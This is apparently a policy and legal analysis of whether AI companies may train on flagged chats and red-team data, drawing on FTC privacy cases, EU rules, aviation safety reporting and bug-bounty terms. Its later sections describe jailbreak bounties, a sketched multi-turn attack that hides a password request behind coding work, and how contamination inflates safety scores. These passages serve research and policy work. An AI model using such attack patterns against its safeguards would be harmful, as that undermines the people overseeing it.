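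Everalbum had used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, and the 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms as well as the data. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) describe this as apparently the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete technology developed from improperly obtained data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called it an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Chopra contrasted it with the Facebook settlement and a $170 million settlement with Google, neither of which required the company to give up its algorithms.

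Two cases against Amazon businesses followed in 2023. One concerned the voice assistant Alexa. According to the FTC's *Complaint for a Civil Case*, Alexa saved recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default, and Amazon used them to improve Alexa for all users. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that keeping children's recordings this way broke the children's privacy law, and that Amazon had sometimes failed to delete recordings when users asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. According to WRNJ Radio, the settlement also barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve any "data product". In the FTC's *Stipulated Order*, that term includes services improved with the data and inferences drawn from it.

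Ring, Amazon's home camera business, is closer to safety monitoring because customers bought the cameras for security. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Ring had let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. It also alleged that some of these workers labelled people and objects in the videos to train algorithms, and that one employee spent months watching women in bedrooms and bathrooms.

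Ring disclosed in its terms that it could use recordings for "product improvement and development". The FTC considered this inadequate because Ring placed the clause in the middle of long legal terms and, before December 2017, did not disclose that people would watch the videos. Ring later required customers to tick a box accepting the terms, but the FTC considered that inadequate too. The case therefore limits how far a company can protect itself by disclosing reuse in its terms.

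The complaint is also relevant to Project Lily, because OpenAI's help pages on training don't mention the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, much as Ring's early terms didn't mention its reviewers. The comparison is limited because OpenAI reportedly anonymises the chats before contractors read them, whereas Ring's staff could search for footage of a particular customer's bedroom.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) allows Ring's staff to review private videos to investigate suspected crimes, prevent harm, or meet legal needs. Ring needs a customer's specific consent to review them for other purposes, such as product research, and accepting general terms does not count. This consent requirement for human review is close to the separate-consent rule.

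| Case | Data | Disputed use | Main remedy for that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Phone numbers given for account security | Advertising | Stop using the old numbers for advertising |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos in private storage | Developing face recognition | Delete the models and algorithms |
| Twitter, 2022 | Phone numbers and email addresses given for account security | Advertising | Stop using the old contact details for advertising |
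| Alexa, 2023 | Voice recordings and location data that users had asked Amazon to delete | Improving Amazon's products | Stop using the data to create or improve products |
| Ring, 2023 | Home security videos | Training algorithms | Delete the models and algorithms, unless technically infeasible |

### What deleting a model would involve

A company that deletes data after training a model on it keeps most of the benefit unless it also deletes the model, because the model has already learned from the data. Everalbum, for example, could have deleted every photo and still sold the face recognition trained on them.

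Everalbum had to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. If the same wording were applied to a chatbot company that had broken a promise not to train on flagged chats, the company could have to delete its main model because of a single chat. That would be far out of proportion to the harm, and millions of people would lose a service they use.

The amount of retraining would depend on when the data entered training. If engineers used flagged chats only in fine-tuning, the company could return to a copy of the model saved before that stage and redo the later work. If the chats entered pre-training, it would have to start almost from the beginning. A small classifier would take much less work to replace, though users would have less protection until the new one was ready. Later models complicate matters further, since a company may train them on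 the same chats or on the first model's answers.

Ring's order is more limited. It covers only models that Ring can reasonably identify as having come from the reviewed videos, and it exempts Ring from deleting a model when deletion is technically infeasible. To use this exemption, Ring's chief executive had to identify the model and explain the reason in a sworn statement. This approach is more realistic for large AI systems, but a company with poor records could truthfully say it did not know which models had used the data. An order for a chatbot company would work better if it also required the company to record the data used in each training run.

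### Changed terms and chatbot companies

A company whose practices don't match its privacy promises can also change the promises. In February 2024, FTC staff warned in a blog post that it could be unfair or deceptive to loosen privacy terms quietly and retroactively, for example to allow AI training. Users who accepted the old terms have already handed over their data and cannot undo that.

The FTC's warning is more relevant to Anthropic's safety exception than to its 2025 switch to opt-out training. Anthropic announced the switch, but it expanded the exception at about the same time without mentioning this in its change log. The concern would be greatest if Anthropic applied the new wording to chats it had flagged under the old wording. The consumer terms did state the exception, so the FTC would have to show that this disclosure was not clear enough.

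Regulators have begun to ask chatbot companies related questions. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and the companion chatbot service Character.AI. He was concerned, among other things, that chatbots assured users of confidentiality while the companies' terms allowed them to use conversations for advertising and algorithm development. The next month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they use personal information from conversations. Both were inquiries rather than findings of wrongdoing, and neither centred on flagged chats.

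### How far the precedent applies to training

Advertising did nothing to make Twitter accounts safer, whereas training on flagged chats can make a model safer, more capable or both. This difference matters most for a classifier. If a company says it keeps chats to detect misuse and then uses them to train a better misuse classifier, the use closely or fully matches the stated purpose. The Twitter case offers little reason to object to that training unless the company had promised not to train any model.

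The difference matters much less for capability training. If a company said it would use flagged chats only for safety and then trained a coding model on the programmer's debugging, it would be in nearly the same position as Twitter. The company might argue that a better coding model also helps engineers find security flaws, just as Twitter could have argued that advertising revenue paid for its security staff. Such benefits count under the unfairness test, but they do not excuse deception, because the user agreed to something else.

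Training the main model to refuse attacks falls between these two uses. Its purpose matches what the user was told, but it also changes the company's commercial product. A regulator would have to consider what an ordinary person understands by "safety". The phone-number cases offer little help with this because advertising was clearly not a security use.

Twitter gave people a specific reason for requesting their phone number, next to the box where they typed it, but chatbot users usually see no message about safety monitoring as they type. In a chatbot case, the FTC would have to rely on privacy policies, help pages and the setting that controls whether chats are used for training. The precedent is therefore stronger for users who have opted out of training than for those whom the company has clearly told that it trains on their chats.

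The Facebook order treats safety uses of face recognition data more leniently than other uses. Facebook must give a separate, prominent notice and get express consent before using someone's data in ways that go materially beyond what it disclosed when it first got their consent. To use the data to prevent fraud or protect its platform and users, it only has to mention this in its privacy policy.

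## Laws that let safety data be used only for safety

For some kinds of safety data, lawmakers have listed the permitted or forbidden uses in advance. The EU has done this for messages that companies scan for child sexual abuse and for sensitive data that developers use to correct bias in AI, and the United States has done it for pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Usually, courts and regulators decide whether a company may reuse data only after the company has reused it.

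### Scanning messages for child abuse

Some email and messaging companies voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material and for adults soliciting children. In December 2020 these services came under the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that protects the confidentiality of communications and did not allow this scanning. Regulation 2021/1232 gave the companies a temporary exemption while the EU negotiated a permanent law.

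Those negotiations are still going on. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records that members rejected an extension of the exemption by 311 votes to 228, and that it expired on April 3, 2026. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned. The member states adopted a replacement on July 23, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It takes effect on the third day after publication, which CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) expected shortly after the vote. The permission is therefore almost certainly in force in December 2026, under a new regulation that runs until April 3, 2028.

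Lawmakers feared that scanning would become general surveillance of private messages. They also noted that abuse victims need confidential contact with lawyers and adults they trust. The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), therefore sets conditions for each stage:

| Stage | Main conditions |
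|---|---|
| Before scanning | Assess the privacy risks, consult the data protection authority, choose the least intrusive technology, and tell users clearly |
| Scanning | Only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse. Text tools may look for suspicious patterns but may not work out what a message is about |
| Reporting | A person must confirm newly found material or suspected solicitation first |
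| Storage | Only for suspected abuse, and only for five listed purposes |
| Deletion | Once the data is no longer strictly necessary, and within 12 months of detection at the latest |

The five storage purposes are reporting the suspected abuse, suspending the user's account, letting the user appeal, answering requests from police and courts, and creating a hash. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image. A company can use it to recognise the same image later, but nobody can rebuild the image from it.

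The regulation permits storage "solely" for the five purposes, and improving the detection tool is not one of them. A company may keep a hash of a confirmed image to find further copies, but it may not keep a suspicious conversation to train a classifier. A company could argue that retraining is part of using the technology to detect abuse, especially since the regulation requires it to minimize errors. This argument is weak because training requires stored text, so the limit on storage still applies.

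This makes the regulation stricter than a rule that allows safety training. False alarms are among the best material for teaching a classifier what to ignore, but under the regulation's preamble, a company should delete data immediately if no suspicion remains. It therefore has to find other training examples to reduce its error rate.

The regulation exempts audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies that were already scanning have eight months to finish consulting their regulator if they start within a month.

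Data protection authorities supervise the scanning, and each company must publish a yearly report. If the regulation took effect in late July, the first reports are due in late January 2027. The reports must include the volume of data, the number of cases, the error rates, the measures used to reduce them, and the retention policy. Companies don't have to disclose whether they trained a model on the data, although an honest account of how they reduced errors might reveal it.

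### Sensitive data for correcting bias

The scanning regulation keeps data away from model training, but the EU AI Act allows some training on even more sensitive data. To check whether its lending model unfairly rejects people of one ethnic origin, a bank has to know applicants' ethnic origins, and the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. Lawmakers made an exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which they justify in *Recital 70* as a way to protect people from discrimination by biased systems.

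The EU AI Act's original debiasing exception to the GDPR covered only high-risk systems. According to *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a bank deciding on mortgages could probably use the exception but a dating app could not. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) describes amendments, in force since July 27, 2026, that extended the exception. It is now in the Act's *Article 4a*, which also covers other AI systems and models if their bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.

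A company that relies on the exception has to meet six conditions:

1. No other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would work well enough.
2. The company limits reuse by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
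6. Its records explain why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The EU's data protection authorities worried that widening the exception would make it too loose. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in January they asked lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity and define the scope clearly. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement restored the strict necessity requirement.

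Suppose an AI company suspects that its misuse classifier flags harmless chats by Muslim users more often than those by other users. It could process data on users' religion to measure the difference, retrain the classifier, and then delete the data. It could not use the same data to personalise answers. The company can keep using the corrected classifier after deleting the data, as the lawmakers intended.

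The exception might also apply to the Lyon woman's chat about self-harm, which contains health data. If the classifier recognised distress well in English but missed it in French, the company could plausibly call this a bias that affects people's health. Article 4a would not apply if the classifier missed distress equally often in every language, because it would then be inaccurate rather than biased. Some companies will be tempted to describe ordinary inaccuracy as bias.

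Compliance with Article 4a is also harder to check than compliance with the scanning regulation. Article 4a requires records but no public reports, so outsiders depend on a regulator asking to see the records. The wider version has applied only since July, so regulators have had little time to enforce it.

### How NASA handles pilots' reports

People in aviation mainly feared that regulators would use safety data to punish those who supplied it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

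The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots and controllers did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts reports from anyone involved in flying.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing and keeps no copy of it. Analysts remove any other details that could identify someone, combine reports of the same event, and enter selected ones in a public database. NASA then destroys the original reports.

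The exceptions are reports of crimes, which NASA sends to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents, which it sends to the accident investigators. NASA also sends both kinds to the FAA, and it leaves the names in all of them.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains two ways US rules protect people who file safety reports. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except for crimes and accidents. Second, when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it may record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of the following are true: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and the pilot filed a report with NASA within ten days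 of the violation or of learning about it.

The second protection was originally much broader, because one report protected everyone involved in the incident. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish this protection in 1979. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of immunity. One airline had given its pilots blank forms, with instructions to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the lost cases were due to the FAA's failure to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who reports and excluding previous offenders.

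The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. The FAA isn't neutral, but the system's design makes the claim credible. NASA can't disclose names it has deleted, and a pilot facing a penalty would have a strong reason to object if the evidence came from a report.

The ban on using Aviation Safety Reporting System reports for punishment doesn't restrict other uses. NASA publishes the reports without names, and anyone can search them. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* used large language models to study them. An AI company could presumably train a general model on the same text.

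Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the main treaty on international flying, is closer to a safety-only rule. Under its fifth chapter, member states may not use data from their voluntary reporting systems to punish staff, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime, and cases where an authority decides that the benefit of releasing the data outweighs the likely damage to future reporting.

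### Whether protection brings in more reports

NASA now receives far more reports than it did at first:

| Period | Reports per year |
|---|---|
| First years | About 4,800 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025, NASA's estimate | 126,000 |

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to renew the programme, predicted "a significant loss of safety data" if reporters lost their protection. It gave no measurements to support this, and the older evidence is limited.

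Eisenbraun gives two examples. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a programme for reporting near misses between aircraft. Reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew immunity about a year in, and it abandoned the programme. In the second example, reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA in 1976. Both claims come from 1979 congressional testimony by people who wanted to keep immunity, and Eisenbraun gives no counts for either.

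The tenfold rise is also weak evidence about the effect of immunity, because the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975. The main change in 1976 was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA. If the figure is roughly right, it suggests that pilots cared a great deal about who held their data, and that a promise from the regulator had not been enough.

The 1979 compromise might have provided a better test of whether immunity matters, since it weakened the protection. Reports increased greatly over the following decades, but this may not show that immunity was unimportant, because other factors also affect the totals. Eisenbraun pointed out at the time that the change could keep the numbers up, since each person involved now had to file a separate report to be protected. Most reports also no longer come directly from individuals. NASA expects airlines to forward 107,100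 of the 126,000 reports (85%) from their own reporting programmes, so the totals partly reflect how many airlines take part.

Reporting can also change for reasons unrelated to protection. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, shows a decline from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. The group thought that the season, safer flying or lower participation could each be responsible. Protection probably encourages people to report their mistakes, but nobody has shown by how much.

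### Applying these rules to AI conversations

The programmer's session would come out differently under rules modelled on each of these regimes:

| Model for the rule | Ban the account | Train a classifier | Train the next model to code | Keep the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scanning regulation | Yes | No | No | At most 12 months |
| AI Act's bias exception | Not covered | Yes, if artificial or anonymised examples would not work | No | Until the company has fixed the classifier |
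| US aviation reports | Only because the session suggests a crime | Yes, without identities | Yes, without identities | Indefinitely, without identities |

None of these laws currently settles whether safety data from chatbots may be used for anything other than safety. The scanning regulation covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably does not apply to a chat with an AI model.

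The argument that protection brings in more data depends on people being able to withhold it. A pilot who distrusts the system can stay silent, but a chatbot company's software logs and scores users' conversations automatically. If the company broke a promise about reuse, its supply of data would therefore not stop immediately, though users could still change what they type or switch to another service.

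A closer parallel is the flight-data programme, in which airlines analyse recordings from routine flights to spot unsafe habits, without pilots having to file anything. A US rule published by the Department of Transportation bars the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines choose whether to run these programmes, much as business customers may be able to choose whether an AI company keeps their logs, but individual chatbot users have less say than either.

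Aviation rules also restrict the use of safety data for punishment, while encouraging people to learn from it. AI companies most clearly need their data for enforcement, which a safety-training rule for chats would permit while restricting some of the learning. Copying the aviation rule would make it harder to ban people who misuse a model, but would still allow capability training on their conversations once the names were removed.

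Removing identities is also much harder at the scale of a chatbot. NASA spends about $3 million a year to process roughly 126,000 reports, which trained analysts read. An AI company has far more chats, so it would have to rely mostly on software, and some sensitive details would probably remain, as they can in Project Lily.

Having a separate organisation hold the data would carry over better to AI. NASA neither punishes pilots nor profits from their reports, whereas an AI company that monitors chats also sells the models it could train on them. An outside body could keep the flagged chats and release only what was needed to train classifiers. But it would have to work quickly enough to keep up with new attacks, and its store of private conversations would be another target for thieves.

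Of the three, the AI Act is probably the best template for a safety-training rule. Under such a rule, a company would first have to show that artificial examples were inadequate, then put technical barriers around the real ones and record its reasons. The scanning regulation's closed list is easier to enforce, but hashes are a poor substitute for training because attackers can reword a prompt hundreds of times, and a simple hash of one version would miss the next.

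However, the AI Act's deletion rule would need to change. A company can check whether a bias is gone by comparing error rates between groups, but it never finishes learning to detect misuse, so the same rule could let it keep chats forever. The 12-month limit for scanned messages is a better precedent, and it is half Anthropic's usual limit for flagged chats.

In AI, outside red-teamers are probably in the position most like that of pilots, because they can decide whether to share the faults they find.

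## Red-team data: who may train on it and what models learn from it

The terms on which red-teamers hand over their attacks may affect how many a company ever sees, yet those terms seldom mention training.

### What testers agree to

OpenAI's public descriptions of its red-teaming programmes cover confidentiality but not whether anyone may train models on the resulting data. When OpenAI (2023) recruited a paid network of outside experts, it told them that their work would fall under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five questions in a biology safety test. The programme's NDA covers every prompt, response, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

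An NDA stops testers from publishing an attack, which is sensible if the attack could help someone make a biological weapon. It may also restrict how OpenAI uses the attack, depending on the terms testers sign. Applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account, and the April contest took place in Codex, which has its own training setting. Testers who had left training on may have given OpenAI permission to train on their attacks, unless OpenAI keeps bounty traffic out of its training data.

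OpenAI has been more open about how it uses the results. Testers' prompts often become the starting point for automated safety tests, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own, then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke its rules. OpenAI has also used red-team data to measure capability. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode had a wide range of voices and accents, and their data helped OpenAI test how well the model performed for different speakers on standard benchmarks. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI says it hopes to use AI to find more of its models' mistakes, partly "to train them to be safer".

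Anthropic has committed to updating its classifiers with data from bug bounties and red-teaming, as noted earlier, so its testers can at least expect their data to be used for safety training. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes moving participants from one invite-only bounty to another, which tested the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants in one challenge, or nearly 900 each. Only four teams won money, $55,000 in all, so most of the text came from unpaid participants. Their failed attacks could still be useful, because a classifier also needs examples of attacks it already stops.

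The security company Gray Swan has the broadest licence. It runs an online arena where people compete to break AI models. As of June 2025, anyone who submitted an entry gave Gray Swan "and its partners" an irrevocable licence to use and share it "for any purpose", which plainly includes capability training. The terms do not define "partners", but the word could easily cover an AI company that sponsors a contest. *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* advertised a contest with more than $130,000 in prizes and giveaways. OpenAI co-sponsored it, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported it.

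Suppose a software engineer enters such a contest and spends forty messages building a realistic payroll program with an AI agent, so that a final request for someone's password will look natural. Only the final request is an attack. The forty messages before it are good training material for a coding model, and under these terms Gray Swan could pass them to a partner for that use. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 red-teamers to AI companies, and some of these red-teamers presumably think they are contributing only to safety. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), a separate agreement for its commercial services, is narrower. It lets the company use customers' prompts and outputs to develop and improve its own services, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

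Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no disclosure policy for researchers who report faults. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

### The HackerOne dispute

HackerOne connects companies, including Anthropic, with independent researchers who look for security flaws in return for rewards. Under its terms for researchers (HackerOne, 2025), anyone who reported a flaw to a client also gave HackerOne a perpetual licence to use the report to provide and improve its services. The terms did not mention AI.

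On January 26, HackerOne (2026) announced a service in which AI agents work alongside human experts to test clients' systems. It described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" drawn from years of testing. Researchers who had done much of that testing asked whether HackerOne had used their reports to build an automated competitor.

SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Register, says chief executive Kara Sprague denied that HackerOne trains generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. Two competitors, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, also said they don't train AI models on researchers' data. SecurityWeek reports that Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems. OpenAI also receives the reports, however,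 and Bugcrowd's assurance doesn't cover what OpenAI does with them.

HackerOne later promised in writing not to "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve" generative AI on confidential data from customers or researchers (Singh and Prins, 2026, *Responsible AI at HackerOne*). HackerOne's *Agentic PTaaS reasoning and context* extends the promise to AI agents. HackerOne does let its AI read reports for particular tasks, such as summarising one for the client. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* points out that this changes the model's answer without changing the model. The article also draws on HackerOne's documentation to offer a plausible explanation for the January wording, which is that the "intelligence" consists of testing methods HackerOne's experts developed from experience, rather than a collection of researchers' private reports.

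There is no public evidence that HackerOne trained a generative model on the reports. But researchers had good reason to ask whether it had, because its announcement used the word "trained". If HackerOne meant that experts had written down their methods, that was a careless choice of word.

The promise covers confidential data, so it may not apply to a report that a client has agreed to publish. Most versions also cover only generative AI. HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) allows the company to train other kinds of machine learning models on what customers provide, and HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* says the company has used such models for years to classify vulnerabilities. This division resembles a safety-training rule, since a model that sorts reports into categories can't find new flaws by itself. The same documentation says that if HackerOne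 ever considered training language models on confidential customer data, it would first get the customer's permission, but it doesn't mention asking the researcher who wrote the report.

Meanwhile, HackerOne (2026) has loosened its contract with researchers. Since May 11, 2026, the licence they grant has covered HackerOne's "business purposes", including developing products, and the contract leaves the details of AI use to separate documentation. A researcher's main protection against training is therefore a public statement that HackerOne could revise. The statement still has some legal force, because breaking it could count as deception under the US law that the FTC enforces, but it would be simpler to put the promise in the contract.

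| Programme | Published position on training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Public rules do not mention it |
| Anthropic's bounties | Results help to update classifiers |
| Gray Swan's arena, June 2025 | Gray Swan and its partners may use entries for any purpose |
| HackerOne | No generative AI training on confidential reports, but a broad licence in the contract |

### Why evaluators keep tests out of training

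Outside evaluators object to training on red-team data for a different reason, which would apply even if every tester consented. A test measures a model's ability only if the model has not already learned the answers. A model trained on 500 jailbreak prompts may refuse all 500 and still fail on a new one, so its perfect score would mislead the company and anyone else who relied on it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in mathematics in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, for which they wrote new problems to match a popular public test. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't always distort a score much.

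A company that turns red-team prompts into tests, as OpenAI does, therefore has to choose which prompts to train on and which to keep for testing. It needs to keep all the variations of an attack in the same group, which a random split doesn't ensure. If a language model has written fifty variations of one attack and half of them go into training, the other half will be too easy as tests.

Evaluators outside the company can't make that division themselves, so they depend on secrecy or on promises. The ARC Prize Foundation chose secrecy when it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Epoch AI, a research group, took more risk with FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded the test, had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and on a separate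 set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. The separate set is a much better precaution, because Epoch could use it to check whether OpenAI had kept the agreement.

Many evaluators mark tests that anyone can download with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that would never occur by chance. They put the same string in every file of the test and ask developers to discard any document that contains it, which developers can do with a simple text search before training. If a trained model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly seen documents containing it.

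BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, included a marker of this kind, but parts of it still got into GPT-4's training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. Markers fail if a developer doesn't search for them, or if someone copies the questions to another website without the marker.

These markers are also awkward for live red-teaming. A tester who typed a known marker into the chat would reveal the test to the model, which might then behave better than usual. The company could more safely attach the marker to the stored record, where the model can't see it during the conversation, but then the evaluator has to trust the company to do so.

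### What models have learned from attacks and flagged chats

The best-known public collection of attacks comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic. It contains 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make models of three sizes say something harmful. The researchers compared an ordinary language model with three safer versions. In one of these, a second model trained on red-team data ranked sixteen draft replies and kept the least harmful. Models using this method were the hardest to attack, partly because they tended to evade the question. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the ordinary models showed no clear improvement with size.

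In its notes on the release, Anthropic describes the conversations as material for understanding attacks, not for fine-tuning. The model goes along with harmful requests in many of them, so training it to imitate its replies would teach it to comply. Anthropic instead used comparisons between replies to push the model towards the less harmful one.

A companion study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), gives a hint about capability. The researchers trained models on people's comparisons of answers, with roughly half of the main dataset coming from red-teaming and half from ordinary requests for help. The larger models improved on standard language tests that gave them no worked examples, while the smallest got worse. The two kinds of data were used together, so the effect of the red-team half can't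 be separated out. The researchers also found that the two halves conflicted, since the safest reply to a doubtful request is often an unhelpful one.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing both uses on one set of records. They collected a million conversations from a public website where people could talk to 25 models, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. They then used different parts of the collection to train a classifier and an assistant. The classifier learned from flagged chats and some ordinary ones, while the assistant learned from about 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

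| Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, trained as a classifier | Sorting harmful messages (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained as an assistant | MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained as an assistant | MT-Bench, open questions marked out of 10 | 3.95 | 6.03 |

The classifier nearly matched GPT-4, which scored 0.71, although the test was small. The assistant also improved a lot, so stored chats are clearly useful for training both. But this doesn't show that flagged chats made anything more capable. The assistant learned mostly by imitating answers from stronger models, and the researchers did not train it on flagged chats alone. An AI company that already has the strongest model would gain less from imitating its own answers.

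*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has the most relevant result for refusals. Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched real chat logs for tricks people use against chatbots and sorted them into about 5,700 groups. They used these tricks to generate new attacks and paired the attacks with suitable responses. With harmless requests that looked dangerous added, the dataset had 262,000 examples. Training on it made models better at resisting attacks without making them refuse too many harmless requests. General ability stayed the same or fell very slightly, so in at least this case, safety training that drew on users' attacks brought no noticeable capability benefit.

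No published study seems to measure how much general ability a model gains from training directly on flagged chats or red-team data. A large AI company could test this without much difficulty by training one copy of a model on 50,000 flagged chats and another on 50,000 ordinary chats of similar length and subject, then comparing both with an untouched copy on coding and reasoning tests. Without such a result, claims that this data is commercially valuable or worthless are guesses.

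Training on typical flagged chats probably adds little to a model's capabilities, since there are so many ordinary chats to learn from. Data from expert red-teaming may add more. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, mention scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. An expert's note on why an answer is wrong is rare and expensive, and it could improve a model's skill at biology as easily as it could improve a safety test. In the most dangerous subjects, making the model more skilled would itself be a safety problem.

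### Experiments with harmful text

Several experiments from 2025 show what happens when developers add harmful text to training data or remove it. They help predict the effects of training on flagged chats, though they did not use such chats.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the pre-training data of small models with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the toxic share from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Models trained on more abuse produced more of it, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards by adjusting their internal activity. After that adjustment, models trained with around 10% toxic data were less toxic than models trained only on clean text. This supports including some toxic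 material in a general model's training data for safety reasons. Because 4chan is public, the result doesn't show that the material has to come from private chats, and larger models might behave differently.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Deep Ignorance*, removing text related to biological weapons from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. This effect lasted through further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

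Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge where guessing would score 25%. Performance on ordinary subjects hardly changed.

Both filtering studies suggest that models learn mostly dangerous knowledge from dangerous text. If so, a company could leave hazardous flagged chats out of general training and lose very little. This argument is stronger for biology than for computer security. A flagged chat about a pathogen contains facts that few people need, but the programmer's break-in session contains ordinary networking code. Removing all text like it would probably make the model a worse programmer.

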